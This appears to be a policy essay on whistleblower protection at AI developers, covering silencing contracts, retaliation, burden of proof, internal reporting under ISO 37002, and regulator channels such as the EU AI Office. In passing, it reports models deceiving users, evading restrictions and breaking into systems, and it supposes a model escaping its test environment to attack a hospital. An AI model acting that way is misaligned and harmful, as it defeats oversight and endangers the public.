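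According to Legal Dive, the SEC does not have to show that a company enforced such a clause, only that the agreement discourages people from contacting regulators. OpenAI's assurance that it never took back anyone's shares would therefore not have settled the complaint. The year before, the SEC had fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for a confidentiality clause with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. It also fined Monolith Resources $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower awards. But the SEC's rule concerns reports to the regulator about securities violations. It would help an OpenAI employee who believed that the company was misleading investors about a model's safety, but probably not one who only thought the model was dangerous.

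### Which clauses fail, and what to write instead

| Clause | Does it meet the standards? | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime ban on criticism, with no exceptions | No. It could stop a public interest disclosure | No ban, or a ban with the exception drafted below |
| Secrecy about the agreement itself | No, if it stops someone from showing the agreement to a lawyer or regulator | People may show it to advisers and authorities |
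| Company consent before contacting authorities | No | People need no consent and give no notice |
| Loss of vested shares, or exclusion from sales, for criticism | No, if the criticism is a public interest disclosure. It is then a penalty | Shares and the right to sell them never depend on what someone reports or refuses to sign |
| Giving up whistleblower awards | Doubtful. The OECD objects to waiving whistleblowers' claims, but the Council of Europe and the G20 do not mention awards | People may keep any award |
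| A ban on criticism that binds both sides | No, unless it has an exception | The same exception as for any other ban |
| Seven days to sign | The standards set no deadline | At least a month, with time to see a lawyer |

OpenAI kept some of its mutual bans on criticism in 2024, perhaps because both sides had negotiated them. Principle 11 makes no exception for mutual bans. A former executive may be glad that OpenAI cannot criticise them, but that does not help members of the public who needed to hear a warning.

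The standards deal less well with people who refuse to sign silencing contracts. A departing researcher who turns down a lifelong ban on criticism may not have reported anything yet, and may never do so. Principle 21 protects whistleblowers, so if the researcher loses shares for refusing, that is arguably not retaliation. Principle 11 is a better basis for an objection, because the company is using its contracts to prevent future reports. Companies should promise that vested shares do not depend on signing anything.

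An exception that meets the standards could look like this:

> Nothing in this or any other agreement you have with us stops you from reporting a matter that our whistleblowing policy covers, even if nobody has broken a law. You may report it inside the company or to a public authority, and you may make it public where the policy or the law allows. You do not need our permission and you do not have to tell us. You may show this agreement, and whatever else you need to explain your concern, to a lawyer or to another adviser who has agreed to keep it confidential. We will not sue you, reduce your shares or keep you out of a share sale because you reported, took advice or refused to sign something that would have stopped you. You may keep any award that an authority pays you. You must still protect confidential information that has nothing to do with your concern. This clause overrides any clause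 that conflicts with it, including in agreements you have already signed.

The words "even if nobody has broken a law" matter most. Companies often write that nothing in a contract prevents disclosures "protected by law", and OpenAI's 2024 reply about "protected disclosures" had the same limit. Where the law protects only reports of broken laws, such wording doesn't help an employee who wants to report a risk that breaks no law.

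A developer also needs this exception in its contracts with suppliers and evaluators. Principle 11 concerns agreements between an individual and the body they work for, but a confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluation firm is between two organisations. The firm may then bind its own staff to the same terms. The OECD suggests that companies write their expectations of responsible conduct into commercial contracts, and this exception would fit well among them.

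### Forms of retaliation at an AI company

Principle 21 prohibits every kind of retaliation. The Council of Europe wants the ban to cover retaliation that an employer has only recommended, threatened or attempted, because a threat can be enough to keep someone from going to a regulator. Colleagues who hear of the threat may also keep quiet. The G20 and the OECD extend the definition of retaliation beyond the workplace to reputational, professional, financial, social, psychological and physical harm.

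The G20 advises countries to put a detailed but open-ended list of examples in their laws. A company should do the same in its policy, since some of the most effective ways to punish an AI researcher do not appear in the Council of Europe's list:

- Shares may be worth far more than salary. A company can cancel them, delay their vesting or shut their owner out of a sale.
- A researcher from abroad may need the employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. A manager who hints that the company might not renew it is making a serious threat, even if nobody writes it down.
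- Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their managers often know one another. A lukewarm reference or a quiet phone call could end someone's career in the field.
- Safety research needs computing power and access to models. A company that takes these away can leave a researcher with the same title and salary and nothing to do.

A company will sometimes have an innocent reason for each of these measures. It may cut a team's computing budget because another project needs the capacity, or suspend someone's access to a model because it suspects theft. Banning all such measures after a report would be unworkable, so the policy should forbid only those taken because of the report.

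The OECD's commentary on A.10 gives harsher examples of reprisals, including surveillance, smears and strategic lawsuits, which companies bring to silence critics. AI developers could be particularly tempted to use surveillance, because they have good security reasons to monitor their staff's computers and could use the same records to find out who has been talking to a regulator.

### Who has to prove what

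A company that retaliates rarely admits it, and it holds most of the documents that would show its reasons. Principle 25 therefore moves much of the burden of proof to the employer. Suppose the contractor reports the mismatched test results to a manager by email. Three weeks later the company declines to renew the contract, although it renews those of two other testers, and explains that it has cut the testing budget. A case under Principle 25 would go like this:

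1. The contractor shows that they made a public interest report. The email proves what it contained and when they sent it. The company may answer that the law does not cover contractors or missing tests, which is why both definitions matter so much.
2. The contractor shows that they suffered some harm. The company may argue that the contract simply ended on the agreed date. The Council of Europe treats it as retaliation when an employer stops using a volunteer's services or denies a temporary worker a permanent job that the contract held out as an option. A refusal to renew is similar to both, though the commentary does not mention it.
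3. The contractor gives reasonable grounds to believe that the report caused the harm. The three-week gap helps, and so does the better treatment of the other two testers. It would also help to show that whoever made the decision had seen the email.
4. The company now has to prove that it did not act because of the report. A budget decision from before the email, with the contractor's post already on the list of cuts, would probably be enough. A memo from the following week would be much less convincing.
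5. If the evidence is evenly balanced at the end, the contractor wins. Under the ordinary rule, the person bringing the case has to prove it, so the contractor would lose on the same evidence.

The Council's text and commentary differ about the third step. Principle 25 requires reasonable grounds to connect the harm with the report, but under the commentary the burden shifts as soon as the whistleblower shows a report and a harm. A cautious lawyer would prepare to meet the principle's stricter test. The two also differ about mixed motives, for example if the company really did have to cut one tester but chose the contractor because of the email. Under the commentary, the employer must show that its action was not linked "in any way" to the report, so the contractor should win. The principle requires the employer to show only that the harm "was not so motivated", which gives the company more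 room to argue.

Employers may worry that people who expect to lose their jobs will file a report to protect themselves, and some probably will. But a company that has already warned someone about poor work can produce the warning as evidence, so the burden of proof does it little harm. The rule is hardest on managers who don't record the reasons for their decisions, and they could reasonably complain about the paperwork.

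If a court applied Principle 25 to the dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three would first have to identify a report or a public disclosure. On Korbak's account of his dealings with METR, he may have been doing routine work with an evaluator, which is arguably neither a report nor a disclosure. Paragraph A.10 would suit him better because it also covers people who investigate harm. If the researchers met that first requirement and gave reasonable grounds for suspecting retaliation, OpenAI would have to prove that the misconduct it alleges was its real reason for dismissing them. Evidence that it had dismissed other people for similar breaches would help its case.

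### When the company sues, and while the case continues

A developer might also retaliate by suing a former employee for revealing trade secrets, or by asking prosecutors to bring charges. Under Principle 23, whistleblowers who followed the national rules when reporting should be able to rely on that fact as a defence or as a release from liability. The OECD asks governments to ensure that people face neither discipline nor liability for making a protected report. It adds that laws against disclosing commercial information should not unduly impede reports, which is relevant to companies that treat almost everything about their models as a trade secret.

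The G20's Principle 9 is weaker, since countries need only consider such immunity. It also keeps people liable for their part in an offence they report. This could matter at an AI developer, where someone who discloses that a safety report is misleading may have helped write it. Immunity for reporting would not excuse that, but a company that wants to hear about such problems should say in its policy that it will count an early report in the person's favour.

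Principle 26 provides for interim relief because courts are slow and some harm is difficult to undo. The Council of Europe has in mind court orders that stop threats or bullying, or that prevent a dismissal from taking effect before the case is over. It suggests that regulators might have similar powers, but does not expect states to set up a fund to pay whistleblowers. AI staff can face very short deadlines. A share sale may close in three weeks, and a researcher whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country before a judge hears the case. Interim relief protects only the person, so it would not delay the release of the model that the researcher was worried about.

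For whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, the Council of Europe recommends as full a remedy as possible, including a transfer if returning to the same workplace would be too difficult. The OECD recommends that compensation also cover indirect consequences. If a whistleblower loses shares when dismissed and the company's value triples during the case, paying them what the shares were worth on the day of dismissal would leave them with a third of what they would have had. A policy or statute should therefore provide for returning the shares themselves.

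The G20 suggests sanctions for people who retaliate, regardless of their level or position. A fine on the company may do little to deter an executive whose shares gain value from a quick launch, so a law that follows this advice should also penalize individuals.

### Advice before anyone reports

Under Principle 28, states should consider making confidential advice free for employees who are unsure whether to report. The Council of Europe mentions trade unions, independent lawyers and other bodies as possible advisers. It argues that advice also helps employers, because whistleblowers who receive it are more likely to take their information to the right person and act responsibly.

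An engineer who loses their job for consulting a lawyer might fall outside Principle 21, because seeking advice does not yet count as reporting. Paragraph A.10 is better here too, since it covers people who "may seek to" raise concerns. A company policy should protect people from the moment they ask for advice.

AI staff can already turn to the Signals Network, the Tech Worker Handbook or a law firm such as Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, but these few private resources are no substitute for the public service that Principle 28 describes. American law also makes some cases more attractive to lawyers than others, because the SEC can pay awards for information about securities violations but there are no awards for information about lawful risks.

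A lawyer can explain whether a contract is enforceable but usually cannot judge whether a test result is alarming. The engineer needs another AI researcher for that, ideally one from outside the company. Their conversation may involve confidential results and, unlike one with a lawyer, would not normally be privileged. The exception drafted above allows it if the adviser has agreed to keep the information confidential. A company uncomfortable with this could keep a list of outside experts who have signed such an agreement in advance, provided that staff can consult them without the company learning who called.

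The company could also pay for a few hours with a lawyer of the employee's choice and require only a bill that does not describe the problem. This would have helped the people who had seven days to decide whether to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

### What a company can promise without a new law

A developer does not need a parliament to define its whistleblowers broadly, remove silencing clauses or guarantee people's shares. It can also accept the burden of proof in its own appeals procedure or in arbitration, and offer a private version of interim relief. For example:

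> If we decide to dismiss you, end your contract or reduce your pay or shares within a year after you make a report, you may ask an independent reviewer to look at the decision. We must show the reviewer that your report was not a reason for it. Until the reviewer decides, for up to six months, we will keep paying you, your shares will keep vesting, you may take part in any share sale, and we will keep sponsoring your visa where the law allows. We may suspend your access to our systems for security reasons, but we may not suspend your pay. If the reviewer finds that we acted because of your report, we will reverse the decision or, if you prefer, compensate you in full, including for lost shares.

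This would sometimes mean paying an underperforming employee for several months longer than necessary. The cost is modest for a company whose staff may hold millions of dollars in shares, and the reviewer could deal with obvious cases in a few days. The separate rule on access addresses a fair security concern, because no sensible company would let someone keep working with a model it suspected them of stealing.

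Other protections have to come from the state. A company cannot decide who bears the burden of proof in court. If it breaks its promise of interim pay, the dismissed employee needs a judge who can order it within days. Nor can a company stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or make another employer ignore a rumour. It can keep sponsoring a researcher's visa during the review, but only the government can let the researcher stay afterwards.

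## Receiving and handling reports inside the company

Most people who report a problem at work tell their employer first. The Council of Europe notes in its commentary that researchers have found this whatever the local whistleblowing rules are, and even where there are none. The fourth decision, about who receives a report inside the company and what that person must do with it, will therefore affect more people than any rule about regulators or journalists.

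### The evidence on internal reporting

The best figures are about fraud and come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys fraud examiners about real cases every two years. In the latest survey, described in ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), each examiner described the largest fraud against an employer that they had investigated since January 2024, provided that the investigation was over and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses between July and September 2025 and could use 2,402 of them.

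Tips exposed 43% of the frauds covered in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Internal audit came next, with 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor first (32%).

An AI developer should therefore open its reporting channel to outsiders, since a customer or a data supplier may see a model misbehave before the developer does. It should also train every manager to recognise a report and pass it on, because the contractor who found the missing test may well mention it to a manager over lunch instead of using the web form.

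The figures probably overstate how well internal reporting works. The survey covers only frauds that somebody detected and solved, so it leaves out the tips that managers ignored. The employer was also the victim in every case. A company usually wants to know who is stealing from it, but it may be much less eager to learn that it has to repeat two weeks of tests before a launch. Although the survey is good evidence that staff notice things auditors miss, it does little to show that companies act on unwelcome news.

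There is less evidence about why people stay silent. The Council of Europe's main example is a set of surveys of American federal employees, taken from a 2004 book. About half a million employees had chosen not to report something. Their most common reason was that they did "not think that anything would be done to correct the activity", and fear of retaliation came second. The surveys covered civil servants more than twenty years ago, and a researcher with unvested shares and a work visa might well put fear first. But a company can make reporting seem less futile with little effort, by answering people and showing them what changed.

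Another survey that the Council cites may interest skeptical directors more. In 2010 the Corporate Executive Board, an advisory firm, surveyed 500,000 employees in more than 85 countries. Of its twelve indicators, employees' comfort in speaking up correlated most strongly with ten-year shareholder returns. People may also find it easier to speak up at a company that is doing well, so the correlation doesn't prove that speaking up raises returns.

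### Who runs the system

Trust, the first of ISO's three principles, means that staff believe in the system. *ISO 37002*, a guide by the whistleblowing vendor WeMoral, quotes a clause under which trustworthiness depends on whether people "perceive that management is committed to the system" and will follow its procedures. Even a company with flawless procedures would fail to meet this principle if its staff expected management to ignore those procedures.

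Impartiality means fairness to the whistleblower, anyone they accuse and the part of the business involved. If a company cannot find an unbiased investigator among its staff, ISO recommends hiring one from outside.

Protection begins when the company receives the report, even if the whistleblower has not complained of retaliation, and it also covers witnesses and the accused. If a company fails to take reasonable care to protect a whistleblower at any step, for example by leaving their name in a shared calendar, ISO counts that as "detrimental conduct" even if nobody meant any harm.

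The board is ultimately responsible for the whistleblowing system. According to Speeki, which sells assessments against the standard, ISO wants the board to approve the whistleblowing policy, set objectives, provide enough resources and regularly review how the system is working. Speeki considers an absent board the most serious of seven common failings. It has a commercial interest in finding failings, but its reasoning is sound, because whistleblowers often report senior managers. At an AI developer, executives usually decide when to release a model, so a report about a skipped test may criticise the people who supervise the compliance team. A reporting line run by the compliance team, as at OpenAI, may be fine for most reports, but staff also need a way to report executives to independent directors.

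Someone also has to run the system day to day. ISO calls this the "whistleblowing management function", and a company might appoint a whistleblowing officer to do it. The Council of Europe accepts that this person may be an employee but wants them to have some autonomy. At the least, the officer should be able to take a case to the board without asking an executive first. At an AI developer, the officer also needs the authority to copy test logs and to get computing time to repeat a test. Otherwise the head of the release team could stop an investigation by saying, perhaps truthfully, that no computing time was available.

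WeMoral lists eight qualities that ISO looks for in the people who investigate reports and support whistleblowers, including emotional intelligence, diplomacy and sound judgement. None of the eight is technical, so someone with all of them could still be unable to read a test log. Speeki adds that investigators should be suitably qualified. In the contractor's case, that has to mean experience of testing models.

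Under Principle 16 of the Recommendation, employers should, "if appropriate", consult workers and their representatives before setting up a procedure. The Council expects people to be more willing to use a system if they have been consulted on it, particularly in large organisations. An AI developer could describe the contractor's problem to a sample of staff and contractors and ask where they would take it. This is a quick way to check whether the company has the clear channels that Principle 13 calls for. If half the sample don't know, or say they would go to a journalist, the draft procedure needs more work.

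### The four steps

The table follows Speeki's and WeMoral's accounts of the steps in ISO 37002 and fills in the roles for a company with a whistleblowing officer.

| Step | Who acts | What they record | What the whistleblower hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | The officer, or a manager who passes the report on | The report, its date and how it arrived | An automatic receipt at once and a personal message within three working days |
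| Assessing | The officer | Whether the policy covers the report, how severe and urgent it is, what risk the whistleblower faces, and the reasons for each answer | Whether the company will investigate, and why |
| Addressing | An investigator with no conflict of interest, and a separate person who supports the whistleblower | The investigator's instructions, the evidence and the interviews | Progress at each important stage |
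| Concluding | Management, or the board if the report concerns management | The findings, the action taken and the lessons | The findings and what the company has done about them |

At least one channel should bypass the management hierarchy, so that nobody has to report a manager through that manager. The company also needs to decide what counts as a report. If only web form submissions count, an engineer who raises a missing test in a meeting may later find that the whistleblowing policy did not cover them.

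ISO calls the initial assessment triage. The officer considers how likely the harm is and how severe it would be for the organisation, its staff and any "interested party", a term that includes the public. A triage form that covered only damage to the company would leave out harm to the public, the main reason for reporting a dangerous model. The officer also has to decide whether to secure the evidence before anyone else hears about the report, which is especially important where an engineer could delete a log in seconds.

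Speeki recommends keeping the investigation separate from support for the whistleblower. The investigator may have to ask whether the contractor had permission to open the logs, and the contractor will want to discuss this with somebody else. Investigators should also presume that the accused is innocent, since the person who signed the safety report may have a good explanation.

Principle 19 of the Recommendation requires reports to be investigated "promptly", which means without delay, given the resources available and the scale of the possible harm. A company with a large budget and a dangerous model therefore has little justification for a slow investigation.

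WeMoral thinks weak programmes are most likely to skip the last step, telling the person who reported what the company did in response. Principle 20 entitles people who report internally to this information as a general rule. The Council argues that this builds trust and makes further, unnecessary disclosures less likely. The company can withhold some details, such as how it disciplined a colleague. But if it told the contractor only that it had "taken appropriate action", the contractor still wouldn't know whether anyone had tested the model. The officer should also keep checking how the company treats the contractor after the case closes, because a manager with a grudge can wait until the next contract renewal to retaliate.

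### Open, confidential or anonymous

People who report openly give their names and do not ask the company to keep them secret. The Council of Europe considers this the ideal, and under Principle 12 people should feel safe enough to do it. In a healthy research team, most safety problems probably come up this way, in a meeting or a comment on a colleague's code. When a report is open, the investigator knows whom to ask, and a colleague can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes.

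Principle 18 also entitles whistleblowers to confidentiality, because the Council accepts that legal protection alone does not reassure everyone. The recipient of a report may pass on the whistleblower's name only with their consent or where the law requires it. The main exception concerns fairness to the accused. If the company can't act without the whistleblower's evidence, it should ask for their consent and address their worries about their position. If they refuse, a court may have to decide.

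How much this exception matters depends on the evidence. The contractor's name can stay secret because investigators can use the logs to prove what happened without a witness. If a manager had privately told the contractor to skip the test, the case would rest on the contractor's word, and the manager would soon guess who had reported it.

Confidentiality also takes technical work at an AI developer. Security staff and administrators can often read internal messages, so the company needs to keep case files on a system they cannot open. If employees use AI agents that search company documents, the company also has to block the agents' access to the files.

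The Council warns that anonymous reports are hard to investigate and that the problems they describe can be impossible to fix. ISO allows anonymous reports but, according to WeMoral, wants companies to warn people that anonymity can limit the investigation and their protection. For example, an officer cannot monitor the contract renewal of someone whose name they don't know, and an anonymous reporter who later sues for retaliation must first prove that they wrote the report.

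Estimates of how many people report anonymously vary widely. ACFE found that only 14% of the tips in its fraud cases were anonymous, while WeMoral gives 52% of reports in North America and 65% in Europe, without naming the source of its benchmarks. Both could be roughly right. ACFE counted tips in successful investigations, and if anonymous reports are as hard to investigate as the Council believes, fewer of them would lead to success. Either way, a company that refused anonymous reports might lose many reports.

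Principle 5 of the G20 offers a middle course, in which an anonymous whistleblower and the recipient can still exchange messages. Software for this usually works like a locked mailbox:

1. The whistleblower opens a web page, preferably on their own device and away from the office network, and writes the report. The system asks for no name or email address.
2. It gives them a long random code.
3. The officer reads the report and leaves questions in the mailbox.
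4. The whistleblower uses the code to return, answers the questions and adds documents if necessary. Weeks later they can use the same code to read the outcome.

If the whistleblower loses the code, the conversation ends, because nobody knows where to send a new code. But the mailbox addresses several of the Council's objections, although the company still can't protect a person it can't identify. The officer can ask the whistleblower which log to open and can report back, and the code may later help the whistleblower prove that they wrote the report.

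The right to warn letter went further and asked for a "verifiably anonymous process". A company can meet this standard for the software by using published code, letting outside experts inspect it, and paying another firm to run the server so that the company's own administrators never see the connection records.

The contents of a report can still reveal who wrote it. If only three contract testers and five engineers can open the test logs, a contractor who writes a report based on them is one of eight people who could have written it, or one of three if the report mentions the testers' schedule. An AI developer is also unusually well equipped to compare the report's style with those people's other writing at work.

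In a small technical team, then, "verifiably anonymous" can only mean that the company cannot trace the message and has promised not to guess who wrote it. Staff can have experts check the software, but they have to trust the promise. A company can make the promise more believable by treating any attempt to identify a whistleblower as misconduct. The officer can also summarise the report in different words before anyone else sees it. Routine checks also help, because nobody will wonder why the company is comparing version numbers for one safety report if it already does so for all of them. Colleagues would probably see through a check invented after the report arrived.

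The company should also protect all eight people suspected of making the report. ISO includes "perceived whistleblowers" among those whom detrimental conduct can harm, so a manager who punishes an engineer mistakenly suspected of reporting is also at fault.

If the contractor trusts the officer, a confidential report is probably better than an anonymous one, because anonymity would hide the contractor among only eight people and the officer could do little to help without knowing who they are. A company should still offer both options, since people who don't trust the officer might otherwise report nothing.

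### The contractor's report from receipt to closure

Suppose that the company released the model in February and plans to launch its successor on Thursday 25 March. The contractor's contract runs out on 31 March. A good system might handle the report like this:

- Tuesday 2 March: The contractor sends a confidential report through the web form, with the two version numbers and the location of the logs. An automatic receipt arrives at once.
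- Wednesday 3 March: The officer replies personally, asks who else knows and learns about the contract renewal. The officer copies the logs before anyone on the release team hears of the report.
- Thursday 4 March: The officer rates the report as severe, because the missing tests concern biological weapons. It is also urgent, because the public is already using the model and the next launch is three weeks away. The contractor hears that the company will investigate.
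- Friday 5 March: The independent directors appoint an outside model tester as investigator. The written instructions are to find out which version the team tested, whether anyone tested the final one, and who approved the safety report. Meanwhile, staff from another team begin the missing tests. The directors also decide that nobody may end or refuse to renew any tester's contract without their approval.
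- Monday 8 to Friday 12 March: The investigator compares the logs with the training records and interviews all the testers, so that the contractor's interview attracts no attention. The engineer who wrote the safety report explains that the extra training had seemed too minor to matter, and produces a message from January that supports this.
- Monday 15 March: The tests finish. The released version does slightly better than the earlier one at one dangerous task but stays below the limit in the company's framework. The investigator concludes that nobody repeated the tests and that nobody meant to mislead.
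- Wednesday 17 March: The directors decide to correct the safety report. They also postpone the successor's launch by a week, because the team had planned to reuse old results again.
- Friday 19 March: The officer tells the contractor about the findings and both decisions, and asks whether the investigator missed anything. The company publishes the correction.
- Wednesday 31 March: The company renews the contract.
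- Friday 9 April: The officer closes the case and records a change in procedure. The release software now rejects any safety report whose version number differs from the model's. The officer will check on the contractor in July and again before the next renewal.

The company ran the missing tests without waiting for the investigator. Establishing who knew what may take weeks, but the tests show fairly quickly whether the model is dangerous. Nobody could estimate the likelihood of harm on 4 March. Because the possible harm was so severe, that uncertainty was a reason to find out more, though a careless officer might have given the case low priority because of it.

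The investigator is the hardest person to appoint. Almost everyone at an AI developer may own shares in it, so even a researcher on an unrelated team could gain from launching on time. An outside tester has no shares but may hope for more work from the company. The independent directors can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by choosing the tester and agreeing a fixed fee in advance.

If another team had tested the final version, the contractor would have been wrong, and the officer could have shown them the results on 4 March and closed the case within two days. If the new results had crossed the framework's limit, the directors would have had to meet on 15 March to decide whether to withdraw the model, so the officer needs the power to call such a meeting.

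### Whether the legal time limits are fast enough

The European Union's whistleblower directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Under those limits, the company could have acknowledged the contractor's report on 9 March and replied in early June, more than two months after the planned launch.

WeMoral's benchmarks give a median time to close a case of 19 days in North America and 69 in Europe. A case opened on 2 March would typically close on 21 March in North America, just in time for the directors to postpone the launch, and on 10 May in Europe. WeMoral also reports that European employees wait an average of 13 days before reporting. If the contractor had first seen the logs on 2 March and waited that long, only ten days would have remained.

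The limits are maximums for every kind of organisation and complaint, and investigating a complicated fraud can easily take three months. Hurrying may also be unfair to the person accused. But a company can decide what to do about a risk long before it decides who is to blame. An AI developer could therefore keep three months as the outer limit for the whole case and set the deadline for the decision about the risk according to what it plans to do next with the model.

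A report may concern a model that the company keeps for internal use. Such a model has no release date, but a team may be about to give it access to more of the company's systems, and a decision on the report after that could come too late.

Managers may object that anyone could now block a launch by filing a report the night before. The answer is that the rule would require a decision, which need not be a delay. An officer who understands the subject, or can telephone someone who does, may need only an hour to see that a complaint is trivial. The company would then go ahead and record its reasons. A policy could put it like this:

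> You may report openly, in confidence or anonymously, to any manager, to the whistleblowing officer or to the independent directors. A manager who receives a report must pass it to the officer the same day, or to the independent directors if it concerns the officer. A person will reply to you within two working days, and within five we will tell you whether we are investigating and why. If your report concerns a model that we are about to release or give wider access, someone who is not responsible for the launch will decide what to do about the risk before we go ahead, and we will record the reasons. We will tell you what we found and what we did, normally within a month and always within three. If you report anonymously, we will not try to find out who you are, and we will discipline anyone who does.

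The five-day limit would be too long for an emergency, but the rule about wider access still applies. If the contractor reported on a Friday that a team planned to connect an untested model to the company's main servers on Monday, the company would have to decide over the weekend.

### How systems fail

According to Speeki, ISO cautions that the number of reports may not reflect the amount of wrongdoing, and that a company receiving none should question whether its system is effective. WeMoral's benchmarks are about 0.67 reports per 100 employees in Europe and 1.75 in North America, probably per year, although WeMoral does not state the period. A developer with 2,000 employees might therefore expect between 13 and 35 reports a year, presumably most of them about ordinary workplace matters, and its directors should be worried if it received none.

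A large number of reports is ambiguous too, because it can mean that people trust the system or that a lot is going wrong. Speeki suggests reading the total alongside staff surveys and other measures, such as how long cases take, how many lead to corrective action, and whether whistleblowers still work at the company afterwards. At an AI developer, some more specific patterns would be worth investigating:

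- Nearly all the reports are anonymous, which suggests that people do not trust the officer with their names.
- Staff discuss a danger at length in internal chat, but nobody reports it.
- Reports about a model tend to close shortly after its launch.
- The officer keeps dismissing safety reports as disagreements, without recording what the decision-makers knew.
- Whistleblowers leave within a year, even though none of them has complained of retaliation.
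- Directors learn about a problem from a newspaper and then find that someone had reported it months before.

None of these proves that the system has failed. People leave AI companies for many reasons, and some reports are only disagreements. Serious safety reports may also be so rare that percentages mean little. If a developer receives four in a year and upholds one, the 25% rate doesn't show whether it handled the other three properly. The directors would learn more by reading all four files, with the names removed.

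The directors could also test the system with an invented report. One director might submit the contractor's story with made-up version numbers and time how long it takes to reach somebody who understands it. The officer should know that such tests happen, but not when, and the director should end the test before anyone questions a real engineer.

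## Going to regulators, independent bodies and the public

Suppose the company had ignored the contractor's report. The officer sent a receipt, but nobody ran the missing tests, and the successor model was still due to launch on 25 March. The contractor could now go to a public authority, an outside expert or a newspaper. The fifth decision is which of these disclosures a law or policy should protect, and under what conditions.

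### Whether people must try the company first

Principle 14 of the Recommendation lists three channels: reports within the organisation, reports to an outside authority and disclosures to the public. Telling a member of parliament counts as a disclosure to the public, even if the member does not publicise it.

Employers usually want people to use the channels in that order, but the Council of Europe deliberately set no order of priority. According to its commentary, a fixed ranking would be hard to draw up because every situation is different, and constitutional rules on free expression would make one impossible in some countries. Under Principle 14, the choice depends on "the individual circumstances of each case".

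Principle 17 encourages people to report to their employer or an authority, because these can investigate the problem and deal with it. Under Principle 24, if an employer has an internal reporting system and someone goes public without using it, a court may take this into account when deciding how much protection to give them. This applies only to public disclosures, so an engineer can go straight to a regulator without losing protection under the principle. The principle does not impose a duty to report internally first, and the commentary warns that an employer may not rely on it to dismiss someone.

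The G20 is more cautious about public disclosure. Its Principle 4 calls for "diverse, highly visible and easily accessible" channels, but includes public reporting only "where permitted by domestic legal frameworks". A country can therefore meet the principle without protecting anyone who goes to a newspaper. The immunity from liability in Principle 9 depends on using one of these channels, so a whistleblower who went to a newspaper in that country could not count on immunity either.

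The signatories of the right to warn letter accepted a stricter order of reporting than the Council of Europe did. In their fourth demand, they agreed that people should use an adequate anonymous process before going public. But they ranked the board, regulators and an independent organisation equally, so nobody would have to report to the company before going to a regulator.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) rejects this kind of distinction, arguing that protection should depend on the warning and not on the channel. It criticizes American law for punishing workers who report to the wrong audience. The argument is convincing when an engineer sends a report to the wrong agency, because the mistake does the public no harm. It is less convincing about publication, because a record of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent is fairly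 safe with a regulator but dangerous on a website.

A sensible policy would therefore let people go to an authority at any time and set conditions only on going public. The company may benefit too. The Council of Europe expects employers to build better internal systems when they know staff can go straight to a regulator.

### Who can receive a report about a model

When the internal route fails, the Council of Europe considers regulators, "where they exist", to be usually the best recipients. For an AI safety report, there may be no such regulator, or its staff may be unable to read a test log. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) mentions documented cases of models trying to deceive users, evade restrictions and get into other computer systems. A labour inspector who received a report of this kind would probably not know how serious it was.

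The European Union has gone furthest towards solving this. Its AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, opened a reporting channel at the end of November 2025. The channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can use a secure inbox to report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, answer questions and follow the progress of the case (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Members of the public without such a connection have to use a separate channel and give their name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

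The contractor would be eligible to report, but the subject of the report might not be covered. The Commission invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act, and the word "other" suggests that the harmful practices must be violations too. The contractor would need to show that the act required the missing test or an accurate safety report. The law firm Kinstellar notes that legal protection from retaliation for reporting infringements of the act began only on 2 August 2026. Before then, whistleblowers were protected only if the matter also fell under a subject covered by the EU's whistleblower directive, such as product safety. Someone who reports a risk that breaks no law may still be unprotected. The channel has nevertheless become more useful, because amendments that came into force in July 2026 expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to Orrick's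 *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Staff in the United States have fewer bodies to report to. In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked people at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices that could endanger New Yorkers, anonymously if they wished. According to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert sought information about "possible violations", so it might again not cover risks that are lawful. An attorney general's office knows how to investigate a company but would probably have to hire someone to explain the test logs. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments to California's AI law narrowed the group of people it protects. Staff there need to check whether the law covers them before they rely on it.

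In an emergency, the police may be the best people to report to, even if they know nothing about AI. The Council of Europe observes that most legal systems protect people who go to the police when a delay could lead to deaths. If a model had escaped from its test environment and was breaking into a hospital's computers, an officer could warn the hospital without understanding the model.

### An independent expert body

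The right to warn letter says that staff should be able to approach an independent organisation, but does not describe it. The Council of Europe's commentary on Principle 14 suggests something similar, that states might set up a public body to receive reports in confidence, mainly for people at small businesses but also "more generally". The body would have no power to fix the problem, which would still be up to the employer or the regulator.

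Such a body could still do a lot for AI staff. It could tell the contractor that the extra weeks of training were enough to make the old results worthless, or that they almost certainly were not. If the contractor was right, it could explain the concern in terms a regulator would understand. It could also tell a company's board, without naming anyone, that several people had reported the same problem.

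The AI Office offers part of this, but it also enforces the AI Act, and someone who only wants a second opinion may not want to start an investigation. Private groups such as METR have the technical skill, but they depend on AI companies for access to models, and a company that disliked their conclusions could withdraw it. A message to a private group is also probably a public disclosure under the Recommendation, which is the legal problem the OpenAI researchers ran into.

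A company can solve the legal problem fairly easily by naming an outside expert body in its policy and authorising staff to give that body confidential information. Principle 14 counts reports to "persons designated to receive reports in confidence" as internal reports, so a message to the body is arguably internal, and staff don't have to guess whether it is allowed. The company should pay the body a fixed sum in advance and should not be able to dismiss its members for an unwelcome opinion.

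### Guja and the six criteria

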